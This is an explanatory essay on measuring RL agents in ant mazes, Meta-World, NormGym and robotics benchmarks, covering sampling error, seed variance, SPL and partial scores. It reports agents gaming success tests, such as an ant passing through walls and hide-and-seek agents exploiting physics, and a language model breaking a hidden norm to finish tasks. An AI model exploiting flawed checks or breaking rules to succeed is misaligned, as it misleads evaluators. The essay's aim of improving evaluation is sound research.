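The scale of a reward is also arbitrary. Multiplying all the rewards of one task by 100 leaves its best policy unchanged but can change which agent has the highest average return over all tasks. It can change an agent's success rate only if the agent trains on the new rewards and learns differently.

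Meta-World's evaluation code computes average returns alongside success rates, both for each task and over all tasks. These returns can be misleading even within one task, because the evaluation ends an episode as soon as the arm succeeds. If the rewards are positive, an arm that succeeds early can have a lower return than one that never succeeds, as with the e^(−d) reward in the ant maze.

When tasks have no natural success condition, researchers need another way to combine returns. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* adds tasks to the ant maze in which several regions carry rewards and the ant has to weigh nearby rewards against distant ones. The paper normalises the returns to a common scale and reports their interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. This limits the influence of a few extreme results, but it can also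 hide a failure. With five tasks and five training runs, the measure leaves out roughly the lowest six of the 25 scores, so if an agent fails completely on one task in all five runs, all five failures could be left out.

### Sampling error

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is an estimate. If an agent succeeds with probability p in each of n independent episodes, the standard error of its measured rate is

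√(p(1 − p)/n)

The measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95 per cent of the time, as long as n is not very small and p is not close to 0 or 1. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Episodes | True rate 50% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 13 |
| 10 | 16 | 9 |
| 50 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 |
| 250 | 3 | 2 |

An agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent could easily score anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent in a test of 50 episodes. The standard error of the difference between two such agents is 10 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points may be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

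The ant-maze papers vary widely in how many episodes they run. One of them, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023), introduces GCMR, which uses a learned model of the environment to help the two controllers cooperate. Its test mazes include a U-shaped one with a bottleneck barely wide enough for the ant.

| Paper | Test targets in the ant maze | Episodes per evaluation | Training runs |
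|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | far end | 50 | 10 |
| Kreidieh and colleagues | two corners and far end | 50 | 10 |
| Luo and colleagues | far end | not stated | 5 |
| Kim and colleagues | far end | 5 | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | far end | 10 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues (GCMR) | far end | 10 | 5 |
| *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* | five goals per maze | 50 | 5 |

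Five episodes are too few to measure a single agent's success rate well. An agent with a true rate of 45 per cent would still fail all five about 5 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues compensate by testing every 5,000 steps, averaging four training runs and smoothing the curves. With a sparse reward in the U-shaped maze, they report success rates after a million steps of 65.1 per cent for their method and 17.6 per cent for the earlier method HRAC. Four runs of five episodes can only produce multiples of 5 per cent, so these figures presumably come from the smoothed curves. Even with only 20 episodes per method, the gap of 47.5 points would be about three and a half standard errors, but a gap of 10 points would be too small to interpret.

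Smoothing reduces sampling error where a learning curve is flat. When an agent is learning quickly, however, smoothing mixes results from before and after an improvement, which makes it harder to tell when the improvement happened.

The formula can also overstate the error. It assumes that every episode has the same chance of success, but Meta-World tests a fixed list of goals, and an agent may succeed at some every time and never at others. If it always reaches 25 of a task's 50 goals and always misses the rest, its score is exactly 50 per cent in every evaluation and has no sampling error. More generally, with one episode for each of n goals and a chance p_g of reaching goal g, the standard error is

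√(Σ p_g(1 − p_g)) / n

which is never larger than the first formula gives for the average rate. A test on fixed goals is therefore more repeatable, though it cannot estimate how the agent would do on other goals.

### The best score or the last ones

Sampling error inflates the reported success rate if researchers report the best of many evaluations, as Nachum and colleagues did for HIRO. If an agent's true success rate stays at 50 per cent throughout training, the best of 200 evaluations of 50 episodes each will be about 69 per cent on average. Real agents usually start near zero, so only the later evaluations are likely to produce the best score. But even with only 20 evaluations at a true rate of 50 per cent, the best still averages about 63 per cent.

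The bias is larger when each test has fewer episodes. An agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding in all five episodes of a test. Over the 200 evaluations that Kim and colleagues ran in a million steps, such an agent would almost certainly score 100 per cent at least once, so reporting its best score would be pointless.

The bias in HIRO's 99 per cent on Ant Maze can't be large in absolute terms, because an agent with a much lower true success rate would rarely score that high. The bias matters more for results in the middle of the scale, such as HIRO's 66 per cent on Ant Fall. It can also affect comparisons between methods. An agent with a true rate near 50 per cent gains more from good luck than one near 0 or 100, and a method whose performance fluctuates during training gains more than a steady one.

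Averaging the last several evaluations avoids the bias. If the true rate is steady, ten tests of 50 episodes each have a combined standard error of 2.2 points. However, the average estimates how well the agent performs towards the end of training, including any bad patches, while a user might want to keep only the best saved version. Measuring that version fairly requires choosing it using one set of episodes and then testing it on new ones.

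### Differences between training runs

Running more episodes makes the estimate for one trained agent more precise, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform if someone trained it again. Training depends on random numbers, which set the network's initial weights and the agent's early movements, among other things. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several seeds, the starting values for the random number generator.

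Let σ be the standard deviation of the true success rate between runs. With m runs and n test episodes per run, the variance of the average success rate is

σ²/m + v/(mn)

where v is the average of p(1 − p) over the runs. The first term comes from the runs and the second from the episodes. Suppose the true rates average 50 per cent with σ = 30 points. Five runs with 50 episodes each give a standard error of 13.7 points. Increasing the episodes to 5,000 per run reduces it only to 13.4, while training five more agents with 50 episodes each reduces it to 9.7. A paper that reports "250 episodes" without mentioning that they come from five agents may therefore seem much more precise than it is.

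OGBench makes its results easier to compare by fixing five pairs of start and goal in each maze and averaging the success rate over them. *Switching Successor Measures* follows this protocol with episodes of 1,000 steps, and reports the standard deviation across five seeds next to each average. In the medium maze, two of its comparison methods had almost the same average but very different standard deviations, with ICVF at 46 per cent (standard deviation 37 points) and FB at 47 per cent (standard deviation 1 point).

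Sampling error cannot explain the spread across the ICVF runs. Even if each run's rate came from only 50 episodes, sampling error would produce a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The ICVF runs must have learned very different policies, some far better than others. The standard error of their average is about 17 points, so the true average could be almost anywhere from poor to good. Someone who trains only once can expect a rate of about 47 per cent from FB, but can hardly predict the result from ICVF.

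The second spread is smaller than independent episodes would normally produce. With 50 attempts at each of the five goals and a 47 per cent chance of success each time, the standard deviation would be about 3 points. The small spread may be luck, but it would also arise if every FB run reliably reached two goals, hardly ever reached two others, and varied only on the fifth. Success rates for each goal would show which explanation is correct.

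In the large maze, the paper's new method, FBπ-Switch, reached 66 per cent with a standard deviation of 9 points, while the established hierarchical method HIQL reached 73 per cent with a standard deviation of 6. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 5, so five runs cannot show which method is better there. The paper reasonably describes the two as comparable.

The same method can score very differently in two papers that share a protocol. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, the hierarchical method HIQL reached 96 per cent in the medium maze and 65 per cent in the giant one. In the 2026 paper it reached 93 per cent in the medium maze but only 5 per cent in the giant one, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Sampling error and variation between seeds are far too small to explain a drop of 60 points. The 2026 paper trained all its methods under a common setup with similar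 network architectures, so the most likely cause is a difference in training. A fair comparison with HIQL in the giant maze would therefore have to train both methods in the same experiment and give HIQL settings under which it is known to work.

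## Successes that should not count, and failures that differ

A simulated ant that waits near its target can raise its return but not its success rate. However, researchers write the test for success just as they write the reward, so an ant may pass it in a way nobody intended, or while breaking a rule the test doesn't check. The test also scores every arrival as 1, whether quick or slow, and every failure as 0, even if the ant stopped just outside the target circle rather than never moving.

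### An arrival through the wall

In issue 259 of the Gymnasium-Robotics list, abagaria reported that an ant passed through walls while training in the current U-shaped maze. The agent received a novelty bonus for reaching states it had rarely visited. It rarely went through a wall at first, but learned to do so "with greater reliability over time". A plot of the ant's recorded positions highlights one trajectory that enters a wall near the start and comes out near the target. abagaria gives no success rates and does not say how often the ant reached the target this way.

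The bonus probably explains the growing reliability. The far side of the wall is new to an ant that has not yet learned the long way round, so passing through the wall earns a large bonus.

According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the maze's half-metre success test uses only the torso's current x and y coordinates, so it ignores the route. An ant that came through the wall and walked on into the circle would therefore receive the success flag and a reward of 1, and with abagaria's settings the episode would end there. Return and success rate would agree, so a check for high reward with low success would not detect the problem.

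A distance reward would be even more misleading. In the larger maze of Nachum and colleagues, the straight line from start to target is 16 units long. An ant that walked that line at 0.16 units a step would arrive after 100 steps with a return of about −800, while an equally fast ant that took the corridor would get −4,470.

An evaluator can catch these arrivals by recording the torso's position at every step and checking whether the path crosses a wall. Path length gives a cruder check. In the larger maze, even a point-sized ant has to walk about 28 units to reach the edge of the success circle by going around the wall, but only 11 by going through it, so any successful path shorter than 28 units must have gone through the wall. Users may need to add such a check themselves, because Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics* lists no fix in its notes for versions 1.3.2 to 1.4.1.

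Other agents have exploited the same physics engine, MuJoCo. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a hide-and-seek experiment from 2020 in which the hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at the right angle. The ramps went through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use them.

The position test also does not check the ant's posture, so an ant that tumbles into the circle on its back counts as a success. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter rule during exploration in AntMaze. A flipped ant cannot recover, so the program marks a run as dead if the torso is upside down or nearly on the ground, even if the ant reaches the goal on the same step. The better rule depends on whether the ant has to do anything after it reaches the goal.

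An ant can also cross the target by accident. For this reason, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends giving a navigating agent a DONE action to signal that it has finished. The evaluator checks the agent's position at that moment, and an agent that never gives the signal fails. The ant in AntMaze has no such action. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls the any-step rate the oracle success rate, and interprets a large gap between it and the ordinary success rate as a sign that the agent has difficulty learning when to stop.

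### A norm that the success test leaves out

A success test can also be accurate but incomplete. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same agents with and without one additional requirement in *NormGym*, a grid world in which a newcomer enters a community of agents that follow a hidden norm. For example, the newcomer might have to order at a café counter and then leave, while the norm allows agents to move only on even-numbered turns. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so an agent cannot know them in advance. A forbidden move is still possible, but it brings a penalty and a red cross that everyone can see.

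Li and colleagues report two measures:

- Task success is 1 if the newcomer completes both goals, 0.5 if it completes one and 0 if it completes neither.
- Joint success is 1 only if the newcomer completes both goals without breaking the norm.

They built the test episodes so that an agent taking the shortest path always breaks the norm.

For one set of experiments, Li and colleagues trained a separate agent from scratch for each norm, using deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action. Each agent trained for a million steps in the café. The sparse reward gave 10 for each completed goal and deducted 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. The dense version also added 6 for each move that shortened the walking distance to the current goal and subtracted 6 for each move that lengthened it. They tried two networks, a plain one (MLP) and one that processes the map as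 an image (CNN). They tested each agent on three new episodes in the café and three in a layout not used in training, so each figure below is based on 150 episodes.

| Network | Reward | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Task success, unseen layouts | Joint success, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | sparse | 10.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| MLP | dense | 39.0% | 8.7% | 19.0% | 1.3% |
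| CNN | sparse | 16.0% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| CNN | dense | 54.7% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

The dense reward raised task success in every comparison, but joint success hardly changed, except that the CNN's fell from 19 episodes to 11 in the café. That fall may be due to chance, because it is only about one and a half standard errors and Li and colleagues trained only one agent per norm in each condition. Someone who saw only task success would conclude that the dense reward had produced much better agents.

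The size of the rewards helps to explain this. Suppose the two goals require 20 steps in total. Ignoring collisions and discounting, an agent that walks straight to them earns 18 under the sparse reward, minus 20 for each violation. An agent that waits for all 200 steps of a training episode earns −20, so walking earns more than waiting only if it causes at most one violation. The dense reward adds 120 for the same walk, so walking earns more even with seven violations.

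However, the dense reward does not help the agent find a permitted route. The bonuses and deductions cancel out along a detour, as they do in Klassen's chain, so a legal detour earns no more progress reward than an illegal short cut.

The agents' behaviour fits this account. With the sparse reward, both networks waited on about 55 per cent of steps in the café, and in about a fifth of the episodes they did nothing else. Their average training return rose from large negative values to −25 for the MLP and −21 for the CNN, close to the −20 that an agent gets by only waiting. Li and colleagues point out that return alone is not enough to tell whether an agent is avoiding penalties or completing more goals.

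With the penalties for violations and collisions removed, the MLP had a task success of 100 per cent in the café but a joint success of only 6.7 per cent, so in 93 per cent of episodes it completed both goals but broke the norm. In unseen layouts, the figures were 23.7 and 2.0 per cent. Subtracting joint success from task success in the table above would not give the same measure, because task success there includes half marks for unfinished tasks.

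Language models show a smaller gap. On familiar layouts, Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, scored 95.7 per cent for task success and 55.3 per cent for joint success. Even if some of its task score came from half marks, the model must have finished the whole task while breaking the norm in at least 36 per cent of episodes.

Joint success also ignores collisions, although the reward penalises them. Agents trained on the sparse reward collided with someone in about 64 per cent of café episodes. If a single test included every requirement, a failure would not show whether the agent had collided, broken a norm or never moved. Reporting each requirement separately, along with the share of episodes that meet all of them, avoids both problems. Robotics researchers have begun to do this for safety. According to *SPECOLA* (2026), SafeVLA-Bench expresses safety requirements as logical formulas and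 reports a gap between success and safety on two sets of simulated robot tasks.

### What a success costs

The sparse Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand has to spin a pen, open a door or move a ball, are commonly scored in two ways. The reward is 1 on every step on which the task counts as solved and 0 otherwise, and the episode continues after success. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier papers commonly counted an episode as a success if the hand solved the task at any step. It instead follows a 2022 paper in scoring the percentage of steps on which the task is solved, so faster solutions score higher.

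The pen task lasts 100 steps. Ball and colleagues take a score of 80 to mean that the policy solved the task in 20 steps. This is correct if the hand succeeds in every trial and keeps the pen in position. But a hand that solves the task in 10 steps in eight of nine trials and fails the ninth also scores 80. So does a hand that solves it in 5 steps but later drops the pen for 15 steps.

The rule also affects comparisons between methods. Ball and colleagues report that their method outperformed the best earlier result on the door task by a factor of 2.5. A difference in speed could produce that factor even if the hand opened the door no more often. If one hand always opens the door after 70 per cent of the episode and another after 25 per cent, they score 30 and 75, but both have a success rate of 100 per cent.

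Some grid worlds also combine speed and success in the reward. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard MiniGrid reward for a completed task as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

with 0 for a failure. An agent that always succeeds on the last permitted step averages 0.1. One that needs only a tenth of the time but succeeds in just 20 per cent of its episodes averages 0.18.

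Navigation researchers often measure distance instead of time. Anderson and colleagues, a working group set up to make results in the field comparable, recommended success weighted by path length (SPL) as the main measure:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of test episodes. Sᵢ is 1 if episode i is a success and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A failure scores 0, and a success scores between 0 and 1, with more direct paths scoring higher.

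In the U-shaped maze of Nachum and colleagues, the shortest route for a point-sized ant is 33.3 units. Four episodes might go like this:

| Path | Length | Success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts both corners as tightly as possible | 33.3 | yes | 1.00 |
| Follows the middle of the corridor | 48 | yes | 0.69 |
| Walks to the wall and back, then follows the corridor | 56 | yes | 0.59 |
| Walks to the wall and waits | 4 | no | 0 |

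The success rate is 75 per cent and SPL is 0.57. Unlike a distance reward, SPL never scores a failed episode above a successful one.

Average SPL can still mislead. Anderson and colleagues note that it is 0.5 both for an agent that succeeds half the time by the best route and for one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time by the best route therefore scores higher than the one that always succeeds. Some users would prefer the agent that always succeeds, so success rate should appear beside SPL.

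Critics have raised several other objections:

- *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that scores for short and long routes are not comparable. A detour of two metres lowers the score to 0.5 if the shortest route is two metres long, but only to 0.91 if it is 20 metres long. Turning on the spot costs nothing, and because success is binary, the average varies a lot between tests.
- *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) argues that the shortest path is often not the fastest. A robot that slows down for tight turns and covers 10 metres in 20 seconds scores 1, while one that takes wide turns and covers 12 metres in 12 seconds scores 0.83. The paper proposes weighting success by time instead.
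- The lengths themselves can be approximate. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a set of tasks in the game Minecraft, the evaluator records the agent's position about once a second. Straight lines between these points can only be shorter than the real path, which makes the agent look more efficient.

SPL also gives full credit for false successes. The ant that goes through the wall walks only 16 units, but the formula divides the shortest path length, 33.3, by the larger of 16 and 33.3, so the ant scores a perfect 1.

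Calculating efficiency from successful episodes only can keep it separate from reliability, but the result should be reported with the success rate. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several robot policies on a microphone handover task, with 50 attempts each. The policy with the most efficient successes succeeded in only 44 per cent of attempts, while two others succeeded in 98 and 100 per cent. A policy that succeeds only from the easiest starts may look efficient because it has no difficult successes to lower its average.

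### Telling failures apart

An ant can have a success rate of 0 per cent because it never moves, because it gets only two thirds of the way, or because it always stops just outside the target circle, and each failure needs a different fix. The table shows five failed episodes in the U-shaped maze, where success requires the ant to end within 5 units of the target. The share of the route covered is the proportion of the 33.3 units that the ant no longer has to walk at its most advanced point.

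| Where the ant ends | Straight-line distance | Shortest walking distance | Greatest share of the route covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 33.3 | 0% |
| At the wall | 12 | 32.6 | 2% |
| At the second corner | 16 | 16 | 52% |
| 6 units from the target, in the last corridor | 6 | 6 | 82% |
| At the second corner, after turning back from there | 16 | 16 | 82% |

Straight-line final distance has the main fault of the shaped reward, because an agent that waits at the wall scores better than one that reaches the second corner. *Teledrive* (2024), a paper on a robot for remote presence, uses a variant called distance to success, which is the distance from the robot's final position to the permitted zone around the target. With this variant, the figures for the wall and the corner become 7 and 11, so waiting at the wall still scores better. Anderson and colleagues recommend using the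 shortest walking distance instead.

Walking distance corrects the order in the table, but its average can still rank an agent that always narrowly misses the target above one that often reaches it. Suppose one agent reaches the target in 60 per cent of its episodes and stays at the start in the rest. If a success counts as a distance of 0, its average final distance is 13.3. An agent that always stops 6 units short averages 6 and never succeeds. The average share of the route covered has the same problem, at 60 per cent for the first agent and 82 per cent for the second. These measures are therefore better for describing failures than for ranking agents. Researchers can report them for failed episodes only, beside the success rate, although a good agent's few failures may come from the hardest starts.

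*Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019) scored an ant in a U-shaped maze by a related measure, the share of the maze it explored. Because that maze is a single corridor, exploring more of it means getting further along the route. An ant in a maze with branches could score well by visiting dead ends.

Time to goal does not distinguish between failures, because an agent that fails has no arrival time. If the evaluator enters the time limit for every failure, the average has the same fault as a penalty of −1 per step, since a fast agent that often fails can beat a slow, reliable one. A curve showing the share of episodes completed by each step avoids this. If one agent arrives at step 300 in 40 per cent of its episodes and another arrives at step 800 in 90 per cent, the curve shows the first ahead from step 300 until the second overtakes it at step 800. A similar curve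 for distance would show how success rate changes with the size of the target circle. An agent that always stops 6 units from the centre has a success rate of 0 per cent with a radius of 5 and 100 per cent with a radius of 7.

For robot arms, distance is often less useful than a count of completed stages. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which tests policies on real robots, divides each task into stages worth 10 points in total and deducts half a point for each retry. A robot that finishes a task of five equal stages with 12 retries scores 4, while one that completes the first four stages without retries and fails the last scores 8. Because the score combines progress with retries, it can rate a failure above a success. *RoboChallenge* acknowledges this and also reports success rate.

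In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a failed episode always scores lower than a successful one, because the task score runs from 0 to 100 and equals 100 only if the robot completes the whole task. Average scores can still favor a robot that succeeds less often. A robot that always fails with 90 points averages 90, while one that succeeds in half its episodes and scores 0 in the rest averages 50. The benchmark therefore reports both the success rate and the task score.

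Milestones can also expose false successes. *RoboGrade* (2026) scores task completion separately from the number of milestones reached, and a contradiction between the two can flag the attempt for review. If the corners of the ant maze were milestones, an ant that went through the wall would complete the task without passing either corner. *RoboGrade* also records harm, retries and whether a robot that failed could still finish without human help. That last label would distinguish an ant that ran out of time from one lying on its back.

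Recent guidance recommends reporting details of the test as well as additional scores. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier criticism that robotics papers give too little information about the number of trials, starting conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and kinds of failure. The survey also gives a formula for the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures, which can equally be used to limit the success rate after a test with no successes. If a robot fails all 20 of its trials, the upper limit on its true success rate is 13.9 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it fails all 50 of 50 trials, the limit is 5.8 per cent.

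Partial scores may also let researchers run fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method for comparing robot policies on such scores while the trials are still running, so that testing can stop once the evidence is strong enough. According to *SPECOLA*, experiments with this approach needed fewer trials than comparisons of success alone. But policies can differ in partial score without differing in success rate, so the reduction helps only if researchers want to compare partial progress.

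More detailed measures have not made success rate redundant. *RoboEval* (2025) also measured smoothness, coordination, progress and types of failure for robot arms, but success rate was still the measure that varied most between policies across the tasks. *RoboEval* suggests that future work might use the other measures to shape rewards, but a measure used this way would no longer be an independent check on what the robot has learned.
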